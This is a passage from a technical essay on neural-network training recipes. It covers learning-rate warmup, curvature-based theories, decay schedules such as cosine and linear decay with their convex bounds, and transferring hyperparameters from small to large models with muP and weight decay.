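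They also removed the need for warmup in a simpler way, by combining fixed rotation with a momentum of 0.98 and smaller initial updates. They still recommend a short warmup because they tested these changes on only a few small networks.

It is less clear why the damage lasts. In a small ResNet, the drop in performance correlated with the number of dead ReLUs, units whose output has become zero for every input, so they receive no gradient. Replacing ReLU with a variant that passes some signal for negative inputs reduced the damage.

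### Moving to flatter regions

A rising learning rate can also change the curvature, through the self-stabilization described in the last section. This works when η is slightly above the limit 2/S, but if η is far above it, training diverges before the curvature can adjust. Raising η slowly keeps it only slightly above the limit.

Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, measured sharpness while training image, translation and language models. One network, a Wide ResNet without batch normalization, diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When they instead raised the rate to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell as the rate rose, and the network trained. For much of the warmup, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This happened whether the warmup was short or long, which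 is good evidence that the learning rate was causing the change in sharpness.

The same network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup when initialized with MetaInit, a method that searches for a flat starting point. Warmup alone could match several such initialization methods. Some networks didn't benefit from warmup at the learning rates tested, including the same Wide ResNet with batch normalization.

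Training can need warmup even when the sharpness is low at the start. Some transformers began with a sharpness below 2/η and diverged anyway, because the sharpness grew rapidly in the first steps. A single measurement of the curvature before training would not have predicted this divergence.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, conclude that warmup helps mainly by allowing a higher peak learning rate. *Taming Curvature* (2026) keeps curvature low early in training by changing the network rather than the learning rate. This also widens the range of peak rates at which a transformer trains stably, which supports the idea that curvature plays a role.

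### Which explanations are compatible

Small weights and high curvature are partly the same explanation for warmup. If the loss doesn't depend on the scale of a weight matrix, halving the matrix quadruples both the curvature of the loss and the effective learning rate of gradient descent. Under either explanation, the learning rate should be lower until the weights have grown.

Agreement between gradients is a separate cause, since it matters more with larger batches. It may explain why Goyal and colleagues needed warmup with batches of 8,192 images when the usual recipe worked without it at 256.

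The benefit of the 2,000 steps with frozen weights is consistent with both the variance explanation and the curvature explanation. Frozen weights can't reach a flatter region, but the relevant curvature for Adam is the curvature after rescaling by Adam's own factors. A better estimate of v changes this rescaled curvature even if the weights don't change. Kalra and Barkeshli use the same measure to dispute the variance explanation.

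### A safe step that grows as the loss falls

None of these accounts proves that a rising learning rate is faster than a constant one. Two theories from 2025 do, under an assumption about curvature. Alimisis and colleagues assume that

‖H‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss and H₀ and H₁ are constants. They call this (H₀, H₁)-smoothness. The condition behind gradient clipping limits the curvature by the size of the gradient, but that size sometimes grows early in training, and the clipping condition would then call for shorter steps.

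The safe step follows in a few lines. Write Δ for the remaining loss L(w) − L*, and S for H₀ + H₁Δ. Move from w against the gradient g. Until the loss climbs back to its starting value, the remaining loss is at most Δ, so the curvature is at most S. By the classical rule, the loss therefore can't climb back before η reaches 2/S, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at

η = 1/S = 1/(H₀ + H₁Δ).

With H₀ = H₁ = 1, the safe rate grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, as the remaining loss falls from 9 to 0. The function ½(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which also served as the example for clipping, meets the condition exactly, because its lowest value is 1 and its curvature equals its value. Starting from a remaining loss of 9, gradient descent with this rule gives:

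| Step | Remaining loss | Learning rate for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 1.00 |

At a fixed rate of 0.1, getting equally close takes more than 50 steps. Some higher fixed rates also do well on a function this simple, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The early fall in curvature

To examine whether networks satisfy the condition, Alimisis and colleagues first analyzed a network with two weights, u and v. Its loss on a single training example can be (1 − uv)². If u and v start equal and close to zero, the sharpness is 2 − 2p until their product p reaches ½, and 6p − 2 after that. It therefore falls from 2 to 1 while the loss falls from 1 to 0.25, and then rises to 4 as the loss goes to zero.

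This resolves the conflict with progressive sharpening, which is the second of these phases, while warmup belongs to the first. The example also shows a weakness of the condition. The condition holds with H₀ = H₁ = 1 in the first phase, but H₀ has to be at least 4 at the minimum, so a bound that covers the entire run gives little information about its beginning.

Alimisis and colleagues then trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using clipped gradient descent at a very low constant learning rate. They estimated the curvature by dividing the change in the gradient between steps by the step length. For much of early training, the estimate fell roughly linearly with the loss. Image models showed the same trend with more scatter. In further runs of the smallest language model at higher learning rates, the curvature fell during about the first 20 percent of the total reduction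 in loss. It then began to rise at the same loss for every learning rate and both initializations they tried.

To test the theory as a recipe, they divided the learning rate by

max(1, loss/C),

where C is a constant that they tuned between 3.5 and 4.5. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the loss starts near 10.8, so with C = 4 the rate starts at about 37 percent of its peak and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. On all three language models this schedule did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than no warmup. The runs used Adam or AdamW, which the proofs don't cover.

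### How much faster a rising rate can be

Alimisis and colleagues prove a clear advantage for warmup only for losses that somewhat resemble convex functions. For general losses, their bound improves only by a constant factor.

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, allow the curvature to grow like a power of the remaining loss:

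‖H‖ ≤ K₀ + K(L(w) − L*)^ρ.

Suppose that the loss is convex, the gradients are exact and ρ is at least 1. Let Δ₀ be the remaining loss at the start and D the distance to the minimum. To bring the remaining loss down to ε, their bounds on the number of steps are proportional to

D²(K₀ + KΔ₀^ρ)/ε for a constant rate, and

D²K₀/ε + D²KΔ₀^(ρ−1) for a rate that rises as the loss falls.

With the rising rate, the term with K no longer grows as ε shrinks. The gain can therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps T if K₀ is negligible. With noisy gradients, the gain grows at most like √T. Both results come from comparing guarantees, and a constant rate may do better than its guarantee on a particular problem.

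They also prove a lower bound that covers decaying rates. For ρ = 1 and any schedule that never rises, there is a function on which gradient descent needs on the order of KΔ₀²/ε² steps to reach a gradient of size ε. The function can depend on the schedule, so the bound describes the worst case, not a typical network.

In their test on a real network, warmup improved accuracy only slightly. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 85.9 percent accuracy with the theoretical schedule, 85.8 percent with linear warmup and 85.6 percent without warmup, and results varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Their proofs don't cover momentum or Adam.

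### Grading warmup

The mathematics of the safe step is general and could have been worked out decades ago. Its premise about networks, that curvature falls with the loss and then rises again, had to come from measurement because the mathematics gives no reason to expect it. The theory came eight years after the practice, when several rival theories already implied that warmup helps. The evidence in its favor is that it led to a new schedule that worked. On that evidence, starting low and raising the rate narrowly qualifies as a conditional result. The straight-line rise and its length are empirical rules. The theory ties the length to the loss, but C still needs tuning.

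A restricted system might not need the theory to discover warmup. Trust-region methods, a standard part of numerical optimization, start with a small step and lengthen it after each success. A line search also adapts to the curvature, and Alimisis and colleagues cite a proof that line search beats a constant rate under a condition like theirs. Running either method with full gradients on a small network could reveal that the safe step grows at first. Some rules for scaling networks up also act as an implicit warmup (see the section on carrying settings from small models to large ones).

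### What too little warmup looks like

The most obvious sign that a run needs more warmup is a loss that becomes infinite or undefined early in training. Gilmer and colleagues saw this after three steps in one network and within 100 in another. A short warmup may not prevent it, since their translation models diverged with warmups of 400 and even 4,000 steps.

A run can also get stuck without diverging, as the German–English model did at a loss near 10. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that most of its gradients had become small within ten updates, so a plot of gradient sizes would have shown the problem long before the loss curve did.

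The mildest failure is the hardest to notice. In the GPT-2 runs of Kosson and colleagues, the loss fell smoothly without warmup, and at first it fell faster than with warmup. The harm appeared only later, and only in comparison with a run that used warmup. A restricted system that judged its settings by the first few hundred steps would therefore reject warmup. If its runs diverged instead, it would probably lower the learning rate for the entire run, which would stabilize training but give up the higher peak rate that warmup allows.

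## Lowering the learning rate: decay schedules

After warmup, nearly every recipe lowers the learning rate again. Here the mathematics is older than the practice. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied searches that rely on noisy measurements and gave two conditions on the learning rates:

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) explains the purpose of the two conditions on the learning rates. The first, that the rates have an infinite sum, ensures that the steps can cover any distance. The second, that the squares of the rates have a finite sum, keeps the accumulated variance of the gradient noise finite. Rates proportional to 1/t meet both conditions, but constant rates and rates proportional to 1/√t fail the second.

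If we minimize the loss ½w² with a constant learning rate η and the gradient noise has variance σ², w keeps fluctuating around zero with a variance of about ησ²/2. Halving η halves the resulting excess loss, but only a rate that goes to zero removes it.

These conditions apply to infinitely long runs, so they are a poor guide for finite ones. If Olmo 3 had used learning rates proportional to 1/t, the rates over its 1.4 million steps would have summed to only about 15 times the initial rate.

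David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990 proposed instead to keep the rate higher and return the average of all the weights visited, so that much of the noise cancels. Most later theory analyzed this average. *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who train networks use the last weights instead.

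### Schedules found by trial

Loshchilov and Hutter introduced the cosine schedule in 2016. Without warmup, its rate at step t of T is

ηₜ = ½η(1 + cos(π(t − 1)/T)),

where η is the peak. They originally sent the rate back to its peak several times during a run. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that language models did best with a single descent that lasted exactly as long as the training. Many teams stop the descent early. Apte lists three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rates end at a tenth of the peak, as Olmo 3's did.

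With a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length of the run, so a user who decides to train for longer can't simply continue. The warmup-stable-decay schedule, which SmolLM3 uses, avoids most of this problem because runs of different lengths can share the constant phase before the short cooldown. Hägele and colleagues showed in 2024 that warmup-stable-decay matches the cosine schedule on language models. Its loss falls slowly during the constant phase, then drops suddenly once the cooldown begins.

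The table gives the learning rate as a fraction of its peak in a run of 10,000 steps.

| Schedule | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√t | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Cosine | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Linear decay | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Constant, with cooldown over the last fifth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

### A bound for the last weights

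Defazio and colleagues proved a bound on the loss at the last weights that holds for any schedule. Suppose the loss is convex, with its minimum at w*, and the mean squared length of the stochastic gradients gₜ is at most G². For any fixed point u, a step changes the squared distance to u as follows:

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2ηₜ gₜ·(wₜ − u) + ηₜ²‖gₜ‖²

Because the loss is convex, gₜ·(wₜ − u) is on average at least L(wₜ) − L(u). Adding up the steps from k to T therefore gives, on average,

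Σ ηₜ(L(wₜ) − L(u)) ≤ ½‖wₖ − u‖² + ½G² Σ ηₜ².

With k = 1 and u = w*, this limits the average loss over the run, which is the classical result. With u = wₖ, the distance term disappears, and the inequality limits how far the later losses can rise, on average, above the loss at step k. An algebraic identity combines the two into a bound for the last weights. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to w*, Aₖ the sum of the learning rates from step k to the end, and Qₖ the sum of their squares. The expected excess loss at step T is then at most

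D²/(2A₁) + G²Q₁/(2A₁) + (G²/2) Σₖ (ηₖ/Aₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Aₖ),

where k runs from 1 to T − 1.

The first term reflects the distance to the minimum and shrinks as the sum of the learning rates grows. The second reflects noise and overshooting over the entire run. These two terms alone would bound the loss at the averaged weights. The third accounts for using the last weights instead, and it is large when the learning rate is still high near the end, because few steps remain to correct the resulting errors.

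For a constant rate η, the third term is ηG²/2 times

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1),

which grows like the logarithm of T and is about 9.8 for 10,000 steps. With linear decay from a peak of η, each of the T − 1 contributions to the sum is about 4η/(3T), so together they stay near 4η/3 however long the run is.

The next table applies the bound to 10,000 steps, using the best peak rate for each schedule.

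| Schedule | Best peak rate, in units of D/(G√T) | Bound on the excess loss, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Constant, with cooldown over the last fifth | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Linear decay | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A separate proof by Defazio and colleagues halves the figure for linear decay to 1.0. The bound for a constant rate is about 3.3 times this new bound, but that ratio compares a loose bound with a tight one. Using the general bound for both schedules gives a ratio of about 1.6. *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* (Zamani and Glineur, 2023) derives the exact worst case for a constant rate with exact gradients, which gives a ratio of about 1.8 at 10,000 steps and 2.1 at a million. The logarithm therefore does appear in the exact worst case, but its effect is smaller than the ratio of 3.3 suggests.

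Zamani and Glineur were also the first to show that linear decay is optimal for exact gradients, meaning that no method that moves along combinations of past gradients can guarantee a better result on every problem of this kind. They proved that no single sequence of rates gives the optimal guarantee at every stopping time, so the user has to know the length of the run in advance.

Linear decay works well because it imitates averaging. Suppose a run with a constant rate visits four points, starting at w₁ and taking three steps with gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃. The first gradient affects three of the four points, the second affects two and the third affects one. The average of the points is therefore

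w₁ − η(¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃),

which is where three steps with rates of ¾η, ½η and ¼η would end if the gradients were the same. In a real run they wouldn't be, because the two methods compute them at different weights.

### Tests on networks

Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep-learning tasks, tuning the peak rate separately for each schedule and using warmup throughout. The table shows results for three of the tasks, and lower numbers are better.

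| Schedule after warmup | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, error | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, error | Language model (162 million weights), perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.0% | 8.0% | 20.2 |
| Proportional to 1/√t | 28.4% | 6.4% | 19.5 |
| Proportional to 1/t | 26.5% | 5.4% | 19.0 |
| Divided by 10 three times | 23.5% | 4.5% | 19.7 |
| Cosine | 23.1% | 4.3% | 18.7 |
| Linear decay | 23.1% | 4.4% | 18.6 |

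The classical schedules did poorly, although 1/t beat the stepwise schedule on the language model. Linear decay matched or beat the cosine schedule on every task except an image transformer. It also slightly beat cosine on language models with 117 million to 3.5 billion weights. At 284 million weights, the loss was 2.888 with linear decay and 2.891 with cosine.

They then replaced the constant G in the bound with the gradient lengths from an earlier run and solved for the best schedule. With vₜ = 1/‖gₜ‖², the solution is proportional to vₜ(vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T). If gradients are large at first and then shrink, this schedule starts low, rises and falls again, so the formula produces a warmup automatically. The schedule improved on linear decay in five of the ten tasks. On CIFAR-10, however, the network fitted the training data perfectly, the gradients went to zero, and the formula raised the learning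 rate so much near the end that training diverged.

### Predicting the loss curve

The bound can also be computed at every step and plotted next to a real loss curve. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the bound, with D and G set to 1, to the validation loss of a language model with 210 million weights, trained at several lengths with both the cosine and the warmup-stable-decay schedules. The shapes of the curves matched closely. Under warmup-stable-decay, both the bound and the loss fall slowly at first, then faster during the cooldown.

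The bound also matched the real runs on the best peak learning rate. In the bound, this rate is about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for a constant rate with a cooldown over the last fifth of training. The real runs used 0.001 for cosine and 0.0005 for the constant rate with cooldown.

Schaipp and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce the drop. The bound for averaged weights doesn't show it, and neither does the bound for the last weights if the gradients shrink towards zero during training. If the gradients stay the same size, the drop appears even when gradient descent minimizes a simple convex function of two variables. For example, when gradient descent on |x| with η = 0.1 reaches 0.05, it jumps back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05, so the loss stays at 0.05 until the learning rate falls.

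Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to choose settings in advance, which is a stronger test than explaining curves that were already known. They supposed that someone had tuned the learning rate for a run of 50,000 steps and then wanted to extend the run. In the bound, the best rate for a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so the old rate is too high for the longer run. They calculated that after step 40,000, when the short run's cooldown would have begun, the rate should be 0.525 times the old one for a run of 100,000 steps and 0.375 times for a run of 200,000.

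On models with 124 and 210 million weights, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Matching this improvement at the old rate would have taken 6 to 7 percent more training. For the run of 100,000 steps, a longer cooldown starting at step 40,000 helped even more.

Another test used the bound to convert a learning rate tuned for one schedule into a rate for another. The bound predicts that the rate should be multiplied by e^0.7, or about 2, when moving from a 20 percent cooldown to linear decay. Runs with the 124-million-weight model matched this prediction almost perfectly. Linear decay at about twice the rate reached a loss of 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with a 20 percent cooldown.

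The theorem covers convex losses and plain stochastic gradient descent, while the language models were trained with AdamW. The difference in optimizer may not matter much, because Schaipp and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-50 trained by gradient descent with momentum. Convexity is a bigger problem. The GPT-2 measurements described earlier show that the loss isn't convex, and Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why the convex theory still fits. The bound also can't be used to calculate the learning rate, because D and G are unknown. It predicts only ratios and shapes, so someone still has to tune the learning rate for one run.

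### The river valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) attributes the drop in loss during decay to the shape of the loss surface. It describes the surface as a valley with steep walls and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream, but gradient noise keeps pushing them up the walls. Lowering the rate lets them sink to the river, which reduces the loss.

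In the quadratic case, the height above the river is easy to calculate. Noise of variance σ² in each of d steep directions raises the loss by about dησ²/4, whatever the curvatures, provided η is small. Suppose there are 2,000 steep directions, σ² is 0.1, and the gradient along the river has length 0.1. At η = 0.01, noise adds 0.5 to the loss, and each step downstream lowers it by 0.0001. If the river starts at height zero, 10,000 steps give:

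| Schedule | Height of the river at the end | Added by noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 0.001 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Constant, η = 0.01 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| η = 0.01, with cooldown over the last 2,000 steps | −0.9 | close to 0 | about −0.9 |

The loss falls by 0.2 every 2,000 steps before the cooldown and by about 0.6 during it. Someone comparing the two constant rates over the first few hundred steps would prefer the lower one, because the higher rate's extra noise shows up well before its extra progress.

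This example is convex, so the river-valley account is compatible with the bound. The bound covers the worst case over all convex functions, while the river-valley account is a claim about the actual shape of networks' loss functions. According to Schaipp and colleagues, the paper's hypothesis is that the valley arises because some tokens are much harder to predict than others.

The river-valley account has some independent support. Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that curvature rises during cooldown, as it should if the weights sink into a narrow channel. But training at the edge of stability would produce the same rise, because a lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness. The river-valley theorem also assumes a sufficiently small learning rate, while networks often train at the edge of stability. The account is a post-hoc explanation, since the drop in loss was already known.

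### Longer runs need lower rates

Apte used a cube-root rule from two earlier papers, in which the best peak rate is proportional to T^(−1/3) rather than the convex theory's 1/√T. To check the rule, Apte trained a small language model with AdamW for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps and tried several peak rates at each length. Once rescaled by the cube root, the best rates were all close to 0.02.

A fourfold range of lengths isn't a strong test, because the two rules differ over that range by a factor of only 1.26. The difference matters more for longer runs. For Apte's longest, which had 376,000 steps, the cube-root rule gave a peak learning rate of 0.0048, and the square-root rule would have given 0.0023. Schaipp and colleagues cite other measurements that agree with the square root. General theory implies that longer runs need a lower peak, but the exponent is still unsettled, and anyone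 planning a long run would have to measure it on shorter ones.

### Training without a schedule

Schedule-free training builds the averaging into the run. It keeps two sets of weights, z and x. The first takes gradient steps at a constant rate after warmup, and the second is the running average of the first. The method computes each gradient at a point between them,

y = (1 − β)z + βx,

and returns x at the end. With β = 0 this is Polyak and Ruppert's averaging. With β = 1 it is a method that Cutkosky published in 2019, which, as Defazio and colleagues note, has the same convergence rate as their own theorem gives.

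The user can stop such a run at any point without a cooldown. This is consistent with Zamani and Glineur's impossibility result, which concerns the last weights rather than an average. The length of the run still matters because the convex guarantee requires a constant rate proportional to 1/√T.

### Grading the schedules

Decay schedules have the strongest support from general theory of any part of the training recipe. The need to lower the learning rate or average the weights is a general result, published decades before anyone trained a large network. The optimality of linear decay to zero is also a general result. It was proved after the cosine schedule had become standard, but the proof uses only convexity and elementary algebra, and a later bound correctly predicted new settings. Real losses aren't convex, so the theory's success on networks is itself an experimental finding.

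The cosine shape and stopping at a tenth of the peak rate are both empirical rules, and neither seems to matter much. Schaipp and colleagues searched numerically for the schedule with the lowest bound, starting from a constant rate, and arrived at linear decay to zero.

A restricted system would probably begin with the textbook schedules, 1/t and 1/√t, and get worse models than practitioners do. On the language model in the table above, perplexity was 0.9 points higher with 1/√t than with linear decay. But the same textbooks cover averaging, and a system that looked for the schedule with the best guarantee at the last step of a run of known length could derive linear decay without training anything. A few short runs on a small network would then show that linear decay works there too.

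## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The Marin recipe tunes the peak learning rate separately for each experiment. Developers of the largest models can't do that, because they can usually afford only one full run. They tune a small model instead, so they need a rule for converting its settings to the large one.

Copying a small model's settings unchanged to a large one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. With the usual initialization and one learning rate for all layers, the best rate changed by about a factor of ten over this range. Training the widest network at the narrowest one's best rate gave very bad results or diverged.

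### Sums that cancel and sums that don't

A hidden unit in a network of width n computes the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose every input is 1 or −1. If the weights are initialized with the usual variance of 1/n, the terms partly cancel and y has a typical size of 1 at any width.

The changes from a training step add up instead of cancelling. On a single example, the gradient for wᵢ is xᵢ times the derivative of the loss with respect to y. Adam's first step moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient, so all n changes push y in the same direction, for a total of ηn. With η = 0.001, y changes by 0.26 at a width of 256 and by 4.1 at a width of 4,096, which is four times the size of y.

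For y to change by the same amount at any width, η has to fall as 1/n. Very wide layers would hardly learn if η fell faster than this, and their outputs would grow without bound if it fell more slowly. Maximal update parameterization, or muP, sets the scaling for each layer so that its output changes as much as possible without that change growing with width.

The input and output layers need their own rules. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n units, a single input equal to 1, and the output f = v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ. Each hidden unit has one input weight, uᵢ, so Adam changes the unit's value by η at any width, and the learning rate for these weights can stay constant as n grows. The output is a sum over n units, so the output weights vᵢ need a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

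The steps in the uᵢ also change the output. Each uᵢ moves by η in a direction that depends on the sign of vᵢ, and together these steps change f by η(|v₁| + … + |vₙ|). This change grows like √n if the vᵢ have size 1/√n, but stays constant if they have size 1/n. muP therefore initializes the output weights with a smaller variance than the usual 1/n.

| Weights | Initial variance under muP | Adam's learning rate under muP |
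|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

In transformers, muP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d. Training makes queries and keys resemble each other, so the products of their entries add up instead of canceling.

### Widening a network 16-fold

Suppose a developer has tuned a model of width 256 and wants to train one of width 4,096. muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16, from 0.001 to 0.0000625. The starting weights shrink by a factor of only √16, or 4, from 1/16 to 1/64. The relative update (the size of the step divided by the size of the weights) therefore also falls by a factor of 4, from 0.016 to 0.004.

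Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe this with a quantity they call alignment. For a weight matrix W with inputs X, the alignment of the weights is ‖WX‖/(‖W‖‖X‖), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The alignment of the update ΔW is ‖ΔWX‖/(‖ΔW‖‖X‖). It follows that

‖ΔWX‖/‖WX‖ = (alignment of ΔW / alignment of W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

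The left-hand side is the relative change in the layer's output. Random weights have an alignment of 1/√n, and the update from a single example has an alignment of 1, so the ratio in brackets is √n. In the example, this ratio is 16 for the narrow layer and 64 for the wide one. Multiplying by the relative updates of 0.016 and 0.004 gives a relative output change of 0.26 for both layers, as intended.

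### The theory and its first large test

Before the tuning method was developed, Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied how networks train under gradient descent as their width n goes to infinity. They considered a family of scaling rules, restricted to those under which training neither blows up nor stalls. In the limit, each such rule either lets the hidden representations change or leaves them essentially at their random starting values, so that the network learns only how to combine fixed features. The usual initialization requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n and leads to fixed features. They proposed muP to avoid this.

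Yang and Hu also predicted how the highest usable learning rate depends on the network's width, n. On CIFAR-10, it fell as 1/n with the usual initialization and stayed constant with muP, as predicted. They assumed plain gradient descent and a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width.

*Tensor Programs V* extended muP to Adam and proposed it as a way to tune large models. The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 design, which has a width of 4,096. The team searched for settings on a version with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, and the search took 7 percent as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's published settings. On the evaluation tasks, it was comparable to the published 13-billion-weight GPT-3 model.

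The paper reports two flaws in this comparison. The new baseline run used a different form of attention by mistake, and the team trained the muP model at higher numerical precision because it had often diverged. Either difference could account for some of the gain. A test on BERT-large is clearer evidence that the scaling rules matter. With settings from a model with 13 million weights, BERT-large diverged without muP but reached a loss of 1.683 with it, compared with 1.731 for an established recipe.

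Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the best learning rate settles first. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) attributes this to low-rank structure in the updates of Adam and gradient descent, meaning that a few directions dominate. Muon's updates may lack this structure, and its best learning rate does shift more with width, but the loss is so flat around that rate that transfer still works nearly as well as possible.

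### The alignment doesn't last

Kosson and colleagues measured alignment while training LLaMA models of different widths. At the start, the ratio of the two alignments depended on width as muP assumes. It soon fell to about 1 at every width and stayed there for most of the run. After that, muP's smaller relative updates make the outputs of wide layers change too slowly. In the example, the wide layer's output would change at a quarter of the narrow layer's rate.

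One reason is that real batches contain many examples. A step changes the output for a given example partly through that example's own gradient, which aligns perfectly with its input, and partly through the gradients of all the others. If the examples are independent, each of the others contributes less by a factor of √n, where n is the width. In a batch of B examples, about B of these contributions add up randomly to √(B/n) times the example's own. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens, so at a width of 4,096 the other tokens' combined contribution would be about 16 times as large as the token's own. Early in training, the gradients of different examples still agree, so the batch acts more like a single example.

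The weights' alignment with the inputs can change too. As weight decay erases the starting values, the weight matrix becomes mostly a sum of recent updates. It may then align with the inputs about as well as the next update does, which would make the ratio close to 1.

### How weight decay sets the relative update

muP nevertheless transfers learning rates well in many long runs. Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. For scale-invariant weights, the relative update is roughly the angle by which a step turns them. Gradient steps lengthen the weights, and weight decay shortens them again.

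The point of balance takes two lines to find. Suppose each step of Adam changes every weight by about η, in a direction unrelated to the current weights. If ρ is the root mean square of the weights and λ the weight decay, one step gives

ρ² ← (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η².

For small ηλ, this stops changing when

ρ = √(η/(2λ)), and the relative update is then η/ρ = √(2ηλ).

The starting weights no longer matter at this equilibrium, and the relative update depends only on the product ηλ.

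PyTorch's version of AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. When muP divides η by 16, the product ηλ also falls by a factor of 16, and the relative update at equilibrium falls by a factor of 4. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. PyTorch users can get the same effect, called independent weight decay, by multiplying λ by 16 when they divide η by 16.

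| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, standard decay | Width 4,096, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Typical weight at the start | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Relative update at the start | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Typical weight at equilibrium | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Relative update at equilibrium | 0.014 | 0.0035 | 0.014 |

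With standard decay, the wide network keeps the fourfold reduction that muP prescribes. Independent decay gradually removes this reduction, which is correct when the alignment ratio is 1.

Several teams had found that muP transfers well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on LLaMA models with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Transfer was poor with standard decay and intermediate with no decay. Without decay, the weights grow until the accumulated updates are larger than the initial values. The size of the weights is then proportional to the learning rate, so the size of each update relative to the weights hardly depends on the peak learning rate.

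The equilibrium also shifts during a run because the schedule lowers η, which shrinks the weights. Apte observed this shrinking in models trained with Muon and multiplied the weight decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak. This replaces η in the formula for ρ with its constant peak value. With this change, Apte's largest model reached the same loss in 30 percent fewer steps.

### muP as a warmup

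If independent decay eventually cancels muP's scaling, the scaling affects only the early steps. If the developer had kept η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 at a width of 4,096, the relative update would have started at 0.064. With muP it starts at 0.004, a sixteenth of that, and in both runs it later approaches 0.014. By the update formula for ρ², the relative update with muP reaches half that of the other run after about 8,000 steps. Kosson and colleagues found that a similar calculation overestimates the time real runs take to reach equilibrium.

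They therefore tried to replace muP with a stronger warmup. They gave wide LLaMA models the same learning rate as narrow ones and raised it linearly over the first 10 percent of training. The best rate transferred poorly, and stretching the linear warmup to half the run didn't fix this. They then multiplied the schedule by a second factor that grows exponentially. For a 16-fold widening, this factor rises from 1/16 to 1 over the first half of the run. The learning rate then transferred well, although high rates were slightly less stable than under muP and the new warmup could need tuning.

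Kosson and colleagues suspect that a linear warmup raises the learning rate before the alignment ratio has had time to fall. ResNets didn't need the extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues still regard muP with independent weight decay as a practical choice, so their result changes the explanation for muP more than the advice to use it.

### Which parts of muP matter

Other rules can transfer settings too. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, using three optimizers and four parameterizations. All four parameterizations could transfer settings. The best combination for Adam used the standard initialization, a constant learning rate for the input vectors, and a rate proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers. It outperformed muP, but it needed a constant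 factor for each type of layer, which they tuned on small models.

Everett and colleagues also found that muP's assumption of full alignment often ruled out the best exponents. If updates aligned with inputs no better than random weights do, the hidden learning rate would have to fall only as 1/√n, where n is the width. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) assumes an alignment halfway between these cases, based on its measurements, and lowers the hidden rate as n^(−3/4). When the width grows 16-fold, the learning rate is divided by 16 under full alignment, by 4 under random-level alignment, and by 8 under the halfway assumption.

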